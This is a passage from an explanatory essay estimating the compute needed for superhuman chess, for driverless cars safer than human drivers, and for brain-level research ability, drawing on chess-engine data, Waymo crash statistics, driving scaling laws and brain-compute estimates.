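- 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP for 136 million
- 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP for 270 million

Stockfish's judgements took another 8,864 days of running time on one machine. At three billion instructions a second, that is about 2 × 10¹⁸ instructions. Even if each one handled 32 small numbers at once, as some instructions on modern processors can, the judgements would add less than 2 per cent to the largest network's training compute. But the network gets nearly all its ability from Stockfish, through distillation, and by the estimate above, each year of Stockfish's development uses some 40 to 400 times as much processor time as the judgements did.

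The next table compares these networks with DeepMind's AlphaZero and its open-source counterpart, Leela Chess Zero. The FLOP figures are estimates. Ruoss and colleagues used a transformer, which performs 2 FLOP per parameter on each of the 79 tokens. AlphaZero and Leela use convolutional networks, which apply each parameter once to each of the 64 squares.

| Player | Network evaluations per move | FLOP per move | Tournament Elo |
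|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | 30 | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 2025 |
| Transformer, 136 million | 30 | 6 × 10¹¹ | 2259 |
| Transformer, 270 million | 30 | 1.3 × 10¹² | 2299 |
| AlphaZero, first choice only | 1 | 3.5 × 10⁹ | 1777 |
| AlphaZero, scoring each move | 30 | 1.1 × 10¹¹ | 1992 |
| AlphaZero with search | 400 | 1.4 × 10¹² | 2470 |
| Leela, first choice only | 1 | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 2292 |
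| Leela, scoring each move | 30 | 6 × 10¹¹ | 2418 |
| Leela with search | 400 | 8 × 10¹² | 2858 |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per position | | almost none | 2935 |

When it plays its first choice of move without search, Leela is as strong as the 270-million-parameter transformer and uses about a sixtieth of the compute. Search multiplies Leela's compute by 400 and adds 566 points, or about 65 per doubling. Enlarging the transformer from 136 to 270 million parameters added less, 40 points for a doubling of compute in both training and play. At that rate, a transformer without search would need about 16 more doublings to catch Stockfish, which would put its training at around 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This projection is very loose because the gain per doubling could easily be 20 or 60 points, and Ruoss and colleagues leave open whether a larger network would ever close the gap. Adding search takes far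 less compute. Even a million games by Leela, at 40 moves each, would take only about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

On this scale, Leela with search is almost certainly superhuman. It is 77 points behind a version of Stockfish that is newer than Stockfish 8 and probably searches more than a million positions per move. That is over ten times as many as Stockfish 8 needs to match Kasparov. It is less clear whether AlphaZero, at 2470, is superhuman, because nobody has calibrated the scale against strong human players in slow games.

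AlphaZero's training gives the clearest estimate because it learned without human games or a stronger engine. Its network has 27.6 million parameters and learned from 44 million games against itself. Playing those games took most of the training compute. If a game averages 100 positions and each takes 400 to 800 network evaluations, the games took between 6 × 10²¹ and 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. AlphaZero beat Stockfish 8 in a match on powerful hardware, using longer searches than the 400 evaluations in the table. About 10²² FLOP is therefore a reasonable upper bound on the compute needed to train a network to play superhuman chess from the rules alone. The corresponding figure for play is roughly 10¹³ FLOP per move.

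### What a better network design adds

Better network designs are still lowering the bound. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) adapts the transformer to the chessboard. It treats each square as one token and adds a component that adjusts which squares the network relates to each other according to the position. Ordinary transformers use fixed measures of distance, which suit text but not a game where a bishop can move between opposite corners of the board. In matches of 2,000 games, Leela with the new network was 105 to 112 points stronger than Leela with an older convolutional network of nearly the same size. By comparison, Stockfish gained about 46 points in the 14 months of work between versions 16 and 17.

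The design may not account for all of the 105 to 112 points, since the two networks had different training histories. Monroe and colleagues also compared small networks that differed only in how they represent position. The new component added 83 points, and a network with it equalled one with the standard method while using about 60 per cent of the parameters and compute. At that size, the design alone reduced the compute by a factor of about 1.6.

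Without search, the full-size network reached a rating of 2374, compared with 2299 for the 270-million-parameter transformer in the same tournament. It used about 1.5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per move, about 80 times less than the transformer. Monroe and colleagues report figures half as large, apparently because they count a multiplication and an addition together as one operation. They also avoided most of the training compute by using games that an earlier version of Leela had already played against itself. Anyone repeating the method from scratch would also need the compute to generate those games.

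### Language models

General language models have used far more training compute than any of these networks, but they play much worse. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, 60 times as much as DeepMind's largest chess network. When Ruoss and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a successor from 2023, against programs on Lichess, it reached a rating of 1755, more than 500 points below DeepMind's network.

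Many later models could barely finish a game. In *LLM Chess*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had more than 50 models play 30 games each against an opponent that picks its moves at random. The models could ask for the board and a list of legal moves. In the main comparison, models without special training in step-by-step reasoning won 0.7 per cent of their games on average, and lost 72 per cent because they failed to give a valid move or command. Reasoning models won 45 per cent, and OpenAI's o3 at medium effort won every game. Against a real chess engine, o3 at low effort earned a rating of about 758 on the chess.com scale, a little above that site's average player.

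Progress since then has been fast. By September 2025, Saplin had reported in *Can LLMs Play Chess?* that GPT-5 could beat an average chess.com player, and Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* describes a large improvement from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3. Liu, He and colleagues tested 13 models in *ChessArena* and found none that could beat Maia-1100, a program that imitates human amateurs. By November 2026, more than a dozen models ranked above Maia-1100 in *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a small public ranking that also includes engines of known strength. The table shows some of its entries, with reasoning effort in brackets.

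| Model | Released | Rating | 95% range | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | November 2026 | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | February 2026 | 2178 | 1973–2384 | 18 |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | September 2026 | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | November 2026 | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | September 2023 | 1643 | 1545–1741 | 118 |
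| o3 | April 2025 | 1334 | 1079–1589 | 27 |
| GPT-5.5 (low) | April 2026 | 523 | 414–631 | 47 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 6 | −82–95 | 204 |

The ranking had no entry for GPT-6.2 Astra. With so few games, the order of the top models could easily change, but they are all clearly far below superhuman play. The ranking converts Gemini 4 Carbon's rating of 2243 to about 2132 on the official human scale, the level of a strong club player. Against a world champion rated 2850, a player rated 2132 would score less than 2 per cent of the points on average.

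Chess puzzles test the choice of a single move rather than play over a full game. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) contains 100 positions, each with one best move according to Stockfish. Epoch AI used a program to generate them from new games, so no model could have seen the answers in its training data. Five people tried 20 puzzles each. The best two, rated 2400 and 2035, both solved 75 per cent, and the others solved between 40 and 50 per cent. When the benchmark came out in December 2025, no leading language model reached 40 per cent. That figure is a year old and predates the strongest models in the ranking. The human baseline is also rough, because a score of 75 per cent on 20 puzzles has a margin of error of nearly 20 points either way.

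These scores probably reflect what the models were trained on, and none of them shows that chess takes more compute than language models have. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, from 2023, is more than 1,000 points ahead of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI almost certainly trained with much more compute. The older model plays by continuing a written record of a game, a format common in internet text, while developers have since concentrated on programming, mathematics and office work. AlphaZero's 10²² FLOP would be one ten-thousandth of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run, so a developer could add practice games to a general model's training with little extra compute, though nobody has shown that a language model would learn from them as efficiently as AlphaZero's network did. The model would not need the practice games if the rules let it call or write a chess engine.

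## Estimating the compute for driving more safely than people

Driverless taxis already crash less often than human drivers on the streets where they operate. As with chess, a working system should set an upper bound on the compute required, but nobody outside the companies knows how much compute the best-documented system uses. Its safety record also covers only some kinds of road.

### Which crashes, which roads, which people

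A claim that a car is safer than people can be checked only for a specific kind of crash, set of roads and group of human drivers. Waymo publishes this kind of comparison for its taxis in five US areas, where they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The table gives Waymo's figures for crashes per million miles.

| | Million miles | Serious injury or death: Waymo | People | Any injury: Waymo | People |
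|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 6.44 |
| **All** | **271.3** | **0.01** | **0.21** | **0.67** | **3.77** |

The overall rates for serious crashes correspond to about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. A fleet with a true average of almost 9 could have had only 3 by luck, but even 9 would be about 85 per cent fewer than 58.

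The human rates come from police crash records and traffic estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo counts only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways, where its cars have driven few miles. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes. It also raises the human rate for crashes with any injury, because an estimated 32 per cent of them are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's reduction would be 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo makes no such correction for serious crashes.

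The human crash rate also depends on whether it counts crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022, US drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo's rate counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the fair comparison is with 3.3.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, independently compared the crash rates of Waymo's cars and human drivers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' crash reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Waymo's cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles over about 50 million driverless miles to the end of 2024, 68 per cent fewer than the 4.06 per million miles for human drivers.

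The two studies use very different benchmarks for San Francisco. Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27 for the whole urban area, including Oakland. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5, and the extra weight on busy districts probably explains most of the rest. The rate for Waymo's cars is 0.67, which is almost 50% below even the lower benchmark.

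### What critics object to

Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, collects critics' doubts about whether these comparisons are fair. Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, points out that Waymo's cars have mostly driven on streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. In the IIHS data, nearly half of Waymo's police-reportable crashes happened where the limit was 25 or less, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. Excluding freeways from the human figures corrects for only part of this difference.

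Many of the cars are also empty, so there are fewer people to hurt. Of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 31 involved a car with nobody inside. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes that set off an airbag are also down by 82 per cent. Empty seats can't explain a fall of that size.

Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that companies should restart their count of miles after each major software update, because the new version could be much worse. Updates also complicate a compute forecast, because the 271.3 million miles were driven by a series of systems, and the latest may use more or less compute than the first.

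The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars. The age of the cars seems to matter little. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90 per cent fewer than recent human-driven models. A comparison with professional drivers is more contentious. One New York group claims that Waymo has more serious crashes per mile than the city's taxis and ride-hailing cars, but Miller disputes this in his newsletter *Changing Lanes*.

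A reasonable standard for this forecast is fewer serious-injury crashes per mile than the average driver on the same city streets. Waymo's cars meet this standard. If the forecast instead requires driving on any road in any weather, no system qualifies yet.

### Why deaths take so long to count

Some people would accept only a comparison of deaths, but fatal crashes are rare even for human drivers. Suppose a car has the same small chance r of a fatal crash in every mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn). The highest rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that would produce such a record only 5 per cent of the time:

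e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3 and r ≈ 3/n

A fleet with no fatal crashes in 300 million miles has therefore shown that its rate is below about one per 100 million.

Kalra and Paddock made this argument well known in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, they used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing that a system matches that rate takes 275 million miles without a death. Measuring a death rate to within 20 per cent takes about 8.8 billion miles at the human rate, because the random error in a count of k events is about √k and that precision requires about 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that some demonstrations of safety would take hundreds of billions of miles, and that the test fleets of the time would need decades or centuries.

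Waymo now accumulates miles much faster than it did when it was giving 50,000 rides a week. At that earlier pace, Koopman's *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* calculated, Waymo would need about 20 years without a death to cover 300 million miles. Its cars drove about 51 million miles between April and June 2026, judging by the totals Waymo published for March and June. At that rate, 300 million miles would take about a year and a half.

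Waymo's cars have now been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025, a human driver in San Francisco caused a pile-up that killed a man and struck an empty Waymo, according to Infobae's *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (2026). Later that year a motorcyclist in Arizona died after hitting a Waymo, and in August 2026 a pedestrian died in a Dallas crash that involved one. The Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of the three crashes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026).

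Waymo's cars had been involved in two fatal crashes after 127 million miles. Counting human drivers' involvements in the same way, Teoh and colleagues found 4,895 in 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million, which would be about three in 127 million miles. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, told Zipper at the time that Waymo's rate was worse than the American average of one death per 80 million miles. Two crashes are too few to support that conclusion, and the two rates count different things. The American average counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash, while Waymo's rate counts every fatal crash that involves one of its cars.

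Waymo's cars had two fatal crashes, both in 2025, in the 271.3 million miles they drove to June 2026. Human drivers would have had about six over the same distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer about 6 per cent of the time, so the evidence favours Waymo but just misses the usual 95 per cent standard. The estimate of six is uncertain because the human drivers also used faster roads and outlying areas. Koopman expects a clear comparison at about 2 billion miles. A forecast that specifies deaths could therefore take years longer to check than one that specifies serious injuries, and the cars' software and computers would change in the meantime.

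### What more training compute buys

Waymo has not published the compute it used to train the system in its taxis. The closest evidence is *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), in which Waymo researchers studied one part of the task, predicting what everyone on the road will do next and choosing a path. The study trained models on 447 thousand hours of driving by human safety drivers, covering 5.6 million miles. That is about six human lifetimes of driving, since Waymo equates its 271 million driverless miles with 300 lifetimes.

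The models were transformers, the same kind of network as language models. Each received five seconds of history, made up of the positions and speeds of nearby road users, the shape of the road and the state of the traffic lights. It then predicted the movements of eight road users over the next 11 seconds, one small step at a time, as a language model predicts text token by token.

Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models with 900,000 to 118 million parameters, using seven compute budgets, the largest more than 100 times the smallest. The budgets probably ran from about 10¹⁸ FLOP to somewhat above 10²⁰. A later fine-tuning step took 10¹⁵ FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used for the smallest model's main training. By the paper's formulas, one pass of the largest model through all the data would take about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. For comparison, AlphaZero's chess training took about 10²² FLOP.

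The models' prediction error, or loss, fell as a power law as compute increased. A curve with an added constant fitted better:

L(C) = a × C^b + L∞

Here C is training compute, b is negative, and L∞ is a floor that more compute can't lower. The floor could come from people being partly unpredictable, from the limited data, from overlapping training examples or from the simplified description of the scene that the models received. A safe driver doesn't need perfect predictions, though. If a cyclist might turn either way, the car can leave room for both.

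The study also shows how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more data. With compute C, the best model size grew as C^0.63 and the best number of training examples as C^0.44, with errors of 0.08 and 0.06 on the exponents. Ten times the compute is therefore best spent on about 4.3 times the parameters and 2.8 times the examples. At equal compute, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, or roughly 20 million parameters against a billion at 10²⁰ FLOP.

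Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that driving relies more on spatial reasoning and less on stored knowledge. That would fit the limits on how much a network can store, since a driver needs far fewer facts than an encyclopedia contains. They also suggest that a model needs a lot of driving data to encounter enough unusual events, because most of the data is repetitive, with long stretches of driving straight.

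Data was the main limit at Cruise too, a robotaxi company that General Motors has since closed. Huang, Wolff and colleagues (2025), in *DriveGPT*, trained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters on 120 million driving segments. Performance on new examples stopped improving beyond about 100 million parameters. Huang and colleagues estimated that reducing the loss by another 10 per cent would take 350 million more examples, nearly three times what they had. A minimum-compute forecast for driving can therefore fail because nobody has enough data to use the compute well. The kind of data also matters, as work summarised in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that adding rare scenarios helped more than adding random ones.

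### From lower loss to fewer crashes

Predicting recorded traffic is easier than driving, because a driver's mistakes change what happens next. Baniodeh and colleagues also let their models drive a simulated car for 30 seconds among other simulated or recorded road users. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision, or if it made much more or much less progress than the human driver had in the same situation. Failures fell with training compute along a curve similar to the one for loss.

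This result matters because earlier comparisons between different driving systems had often found that better predictions did not lead to better driving, whereas the systems here differed only in scale. Waymo's *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* concludes that more data and compute can improve real-world driving. The study supports the direction of that claim but gives no rate at which crashes would fall.

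The simulated failures are too different from crashes to show how often a system would crash on real roads. A car can fail a run by driving more cautiously than the human did, without endangering anyone. The runs are also too short to capture many serious crashes. At the average speed in Waymo's data, a 30-second run covers about a tenth of a mile, while human drivers have a serious-injury crash about once in 4.8 million miles. Seeing one such crash would take about 46 million ordinary runs at the human rate and around 900 million at Waymo's. Developers can concentrate on dangerous situations instead, but then they have to know how often each situation occurs on real roads.

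The study also leaves out perception. Its models received a list of road users and traffic lights that another system had extracted from sensor data. Producing such a list from camera images and other sensor readings may take more compute than planning does.

The studies that *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) reviews mostly relate the amount of training data to prediction error or to scores on driving tests. Nobody appears to have published a curve relating training FLOP to crashes per mile, so a forecaster can't work out how much training compute a given level of safety requires. There is also no documented training compute total for a system known to be safe.

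### The computer in the car

The compute a car uses while driving is easier to estimate, since the computer has to fit in the car. In 2019 Tesla announced a driving computer that could perform 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The seventh-generation robotaxi from Pony.ai, a Chinese company, has four Nvidia chips that together can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. These are peak speeds for 8-bit integer operations, not FLOP/s, and the driving programs will use only part of that capacity.

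Neither figure is a proper upper bound on the compute for safe driving. Tesla's 2019 computer went into cars that a person had to supervise. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that companies other than Waymo don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Waymo has the safety record but doesn't publish its computer's speed.

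A car's power supply roughly limits its onboard compute. Ten of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips would provide about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and draw about 7 kilowatts, which would drain a typical electric car's battery in about half a day even if the car never moved. Waymo's cars therefore probably run on less than 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ seems a fair guess.

Planning needs only a small part of this. In the simulations by Baniodeh and colleagues, the car made a new plan ten times a second and considered 128 possible paths each time. By the paper's formulas, the largest model would need about 5 × 10¹² FLOP/s to do this. A smaller model could sometimes match a larger one by sampling more paths, but beyond a certain point the larger model needed less compute. Driving therefore has a limited version of the trade-off between training and search that Jones measured in Hex.

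At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and 12.5 miles per hour, the typical speed in Waymo's data, driving one mile takes about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Driving 271 million miles would take 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, tens of thousands of times the largest training budget in the scaling study. As in Hex, such heavy use justifies more training if that allows a smaller model in the car.

### What stands in for compute

Unlike a person driving in a strange town, Waymo's cars have a stored map of the road layout, so they don't have to work all of it out from what they see. This replaces some calculation with storage, as a chess program does when it looks up its opening moves.

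They also carry lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. A car with only cameras has to infer distance from images. Tesla's cars have no lidar, and in October 2026 its robotaxis in Austin stopped running at 11 p.m. Elon Musk said the main problem was avoiding pets that are hard to see in the dark. Processing lidar readings also takes compute, so it is unclear how much lidar saves, but it supplies information that more compute might not recover from a dark image.

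Waymo avoids some of the hardest driving conditions by operating in chosen cities. The places in its record have no appreciable snowfall, for example. The same computer might not be enough if the cars had to handle snow or unmapped roads.

When a car can't interpret something on the road, it can send a request for help to a person in a remote centre. Waymo says this person gives the car extra information while it continues to drive itself, and outside auditors have approved the arrangement. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University, argues that safety claims should include how much of this help the cars receive. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymos stopped in the road and blocked junctions. A FLOP count for the car excludes the thinking done by remote staff, so forecasters should state whether they allow such help.

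### Cars as evidence about the brain

The small computers in cars have also been used to argue against forecasts based on the brain. In 2023, two forecasters estimated that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, and gave AI less than a 15 per cent chance of doing everything a brain can with 10¹⁷ FLOP/s by 2043. A critic replied that driving uses many of the brain's strengths, including perception, prediction, planning and control. If driving takes a tenth of a brain, the forecasters' figures imply that even 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would probably be too little for it, but cars were already driving with roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

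One of the forecasters agreed that the argument was good but was reluctant to change the estimate. If driving takes 1 per cent of a brain's compute, it needs 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Early AI systems might need far more or far less compute than a brain does, so the forecaster widened the range by four orders of magnitude each way, to between 10¹⁴ and 10²³ FLOP/s. The cars' compute is then at the very bottom of the range, which is surprising but not impossible. The forecaster added that the cars still drove worse than people did in crowded car parks, in heavy snow and when a firefighter was waving traffic past a burning car, and that these abilities might require orders of magnitude more compute.

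Waymo's record has since largely settled that such cars can have fewer serious crashes than people on the streets they use, but not what driving everywhere would take, so that part of the reply is still valid. The widened range is a weaker defence, because it spans nine orders of magnitude and is compatible with almost any car. The critic's argument is strongest against anyone who multiplies the brain's speed by the share of the brain that driving uses and treats the result as a minimum. With the forecasters' figures, that minimum would be at least 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which is too high by a factor of at least 100, and probably 1,000 or more, for city streets with maps, lidar and remote help.

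## Estimating research ability from the human brain

The human brain can do research, and it can also drive and play chess, though not at a superhuman level. It was the only system known to do research when forecasters first tried to estimate how much compute research requires. AI systems have since done some research too, including the November 2026 proofs of VP ≠ VNP, but some of the most influential estimates are still based on the brain. Most of these start with the speed a computer would need to match the brain.

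### Counting the brain's signals

Carlsmith wrote *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker interested in AI timelines. He consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough for any task a brain can perform.

The method he takes most seriously counts the signals that pass between cells. The brain has about 100 billion neurons. When a neuron fires, it sends an electrical pulse, or spike, to other neurons across junctions called synapses. The calculation is

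(10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spikes per second) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses per second

Many earlier estimates assumed a much higher rate, often about 100 spikes per second per neuron. The brain could hardly sustain that. By one calculation, even a rate of 1.8 in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

In the simplest model, a spike raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by a fixed amount, which takes one addition. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per spike, in case the timing and randomness of the signals matter. He allows a similar amount for learning, which changes the strength of synapses. These assumptions give a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

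A model also has to compute when each neuron fires. The brain has at least 1,000 times fewer neurons than synapses, but a model may need to update every neuron 1,000 times a second, whether or not a spike arrives. This step therefore takes about as much compute as modelling the synapses, between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The brain has other signals, such as slowly spreading chemicals, but Carlsmith expects them to add little because most are slower, less precise or less common.

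### Retinas, heat and messages

The second method starts with a part of the nervous system whose job a computer can already do. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that matching the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, takes 10⁹ calculations a second. He multiplied this by 100,000 to get 10¹⁴ for the whole brain.

Carlsmith gives this method less weight because the retina may not be typical of the brain, and nobody is sure how much computation it would take to fully reproduce what the retina does. Some neural networks that predict the firing of retinal cells need at least 10⁷ FLOP/s per cell. At that rate, the million or so cells that carry the retina's output would require 10¹³ FLOP/s, or 10,000 times Moravec's figure, if no computation were shared between cells.

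The third method uses heat to set a ceiling. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least

k × T × ln 2

of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If each FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain can't be doing the equivalent of more than 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument airtight, but he thinks it unlikely that the requirement is above this kind of ceiling. The true figure could be far below it, since a typical spike in the cortex gives off at least ten billion times kT.

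The fourth method compares how fast brains and computers move information. The research group AI Impacts estimated that the brain passes between 1.8 × 10¹³ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ messages a second along its connections. A small sample of computers performed about 600 FLOP for every such message. If the same ratio held for the brain, it would perform about 10¹⁶ to 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith mentioned this method mainly to encourage further work and did not check the estimate.

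He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about the peak speed of one H100 chip, is enough, and gives less than a 10 per cent chance that the task requires more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. The estimate assumes that the computer has enough memory, can move data fast enough and has the right program, which may be very hard to write or train.

### Enough is not the minimum

Carlsmith writes that "None of these methods are direct guides to the minimum possible FLOP/s budget". The brain, like any working example, can set only an upper bound on that minimum.

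The brain also gives a less certain upper bound for research than AlphaZero gives for chess. AlphaZero ran on known hardware, but nobody has run a program that does everything a brain does, so the FLOP figure for the brain depends on a theory of which of the brain's details matter.

An estimate based on the human brain can be far above the minimum compute a task needs, as it is for chess. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain that thinks about a move for three minutes uses 1.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Stockfish 8 can choose a move of Kasparov's standard with at most about 2 billion instructions, roughly 90 million times fewer. By contrast, the computers in driverless cars probably run at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, close to the estimate for a whole brain.

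Nobody knows whether research is more like chess or driving in this respect. Paul Christiano, who offered the prizes for measuring progress in chess software, said in 2018 that science clearly makes better use of the brain than chess does, but it was unclear how much better. He thought an intelligence no greater than a crow's, but designed for science, might conceivably outdo people at it. He also told Carlsmith he expected the brain to be close to maximally efficient at some tasks that use most of its resources. If research is one of those tasks, the brain estimate is close to the minimum, but if a crow-sized system is enough, the estimate is much too high.

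### The case for a gaming computer

The researcher Steven Byrnes argues for a figure near the bottom of the range. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gives a 75 per cent chance that a gaming computer from that year could run, at human speed, an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann. The computer has an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, which performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

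Byrnes assumes that developers have known how to build such an AI for about three years and have spent that time making it more efficient. The estimate is therefore not a forecast of the compute used by the first such AI, or of the minimum with methods known in 2023.

Byrnes starts with the count of spikes but uses the lower figure of 10¹⁴ synapses, which gives at most 10¹⁴ spikes through synapses per second. At one FLOP per spike, the card is already about fast enough. He then argues that the true requirement is perhaps 100 times lower, because a program that uses the brain's methods doesn't have to imitate its cells. His example is the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990 that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who tried to reproduce its circuits exactly struggled to reach full speed on a 3-gigahertz computer, while rougher imitations had played the same games on 25-megahertz machines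 in the 1990s. The example supports his claim that the requirement is lower, but the factor of 100 is a guess, as he says himself.

His estimate of memory is more surprising. He guesses that a tenth of the cortex mainly stores the kind of knowledge language models have, such as vocabulary and celebrity gossip. GPT-3 would probably compress to 100 gigabytes, and he guesses that it holds 100 times as much of this knowledge as a person does. A tenth of the cortex would then store one gigabyte and the whole cortex 10 gigabytes, or just under 100 billion bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a network with 28 billion parameters could store this much.

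With 10¹⁴ synapses, the brain would then store only about a thousandth of a bit in each. Byrnes suggests that this is because synapses also do the calculating. If the brain uses one fact in 1,000 different calculations, it may need 1,000 synapses for that fact.

In 2024 he raised the memory limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. He kept his 75 per cent estimate, although the card itself has only 24 gigabytes of memory.

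### Objections to the low estimate

Jacob Cannell, who has made his own brain-based forecasts, objects that compressing the brain's memory would increase the compute needed to use it. A large, sparse network can use a few connections at a time, while a compact one may have to use nearly all its parameters for every thought. But the large network would need more memory bandwidth than the card has. If each of 10¹⁴ signals a second requires reading one byte, the card has to read 10¹⁴ bytes a second, and it can read only 10¹².

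Byrnes replies that the brain's huge network doesn't seem to save any operations. He puts one forward and backward pass through GPT-3 at 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP. If the parts of the cortex that handle language account for a tenth of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, they use 3 × 10¹² FLOP in the third of a second that a thought might take, which is ten times as much as GPT-3. But at the usual six FLOP per parameter, GPT-3's pass would take about 10¹² FLOP, so the cortex would use only three times as much. The comparison also depends on whether one pass through GPT-3 achieves as much as one human thought, which is hard to judge.

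A second objection is that the memory estimate is circular. It assumes that a 2022 language model holds more knowledge than a person needs, but how much a system must store to match an expert is the open question. Byrnes answers that people's main advantage over AI was always the ability to work out how to do something new, rather than stored knowledge.

Learning may also take far more than one FLOP per spike. If the chemistry inside a synapse matters, a model might need 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second, which would bring the total to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Byrnes worries most that researchers will miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and compensate with much larger systems. In that case the absolute minimum could still be low, but the minimum with known methods would be orders of magnitude higher.

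### Why the estimates differ by a factor of millions

The two forecasters in the dispute about cars put the brain at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, at least a million times the 10¹⁴ estimate. Disagreement about the number of synapses explains only a factor of ten. The level of detail matters much more, as Carlsmith's whole-brain figures in the next table show.

| What the computer models | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
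| Each neuron as a simple switch, 100 times a second | 10¹³ |
| Each spike at each synapse, with one operation | 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ |
| Each neuron with a simple spiking model, every millisecond | 10¹⁵ |
| Each neuron's electrical currents, every tenth of a millisecond | 10¹⁷ |
| Each synapse every millisecond, with or without a spike | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ |
| Each neuron as a deep neural network | 10²¹ |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

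Updating every synapse each millisecond, instead of only when a spike arrives, multiplies the compute required by 1,000 to 10,000. The figure of 10²¹ FLOP/s comes from work by David Beniaguev and colleagues, who trained a seven-layer network to imitate a detailed simulation of one type of neuron. The network predicts the simulated neuron's spikes to the millisecond and uses about 10⁷ FLOP per millisecond. That is 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron, or 10²¹ FLOP/s for 100 billion neurons.

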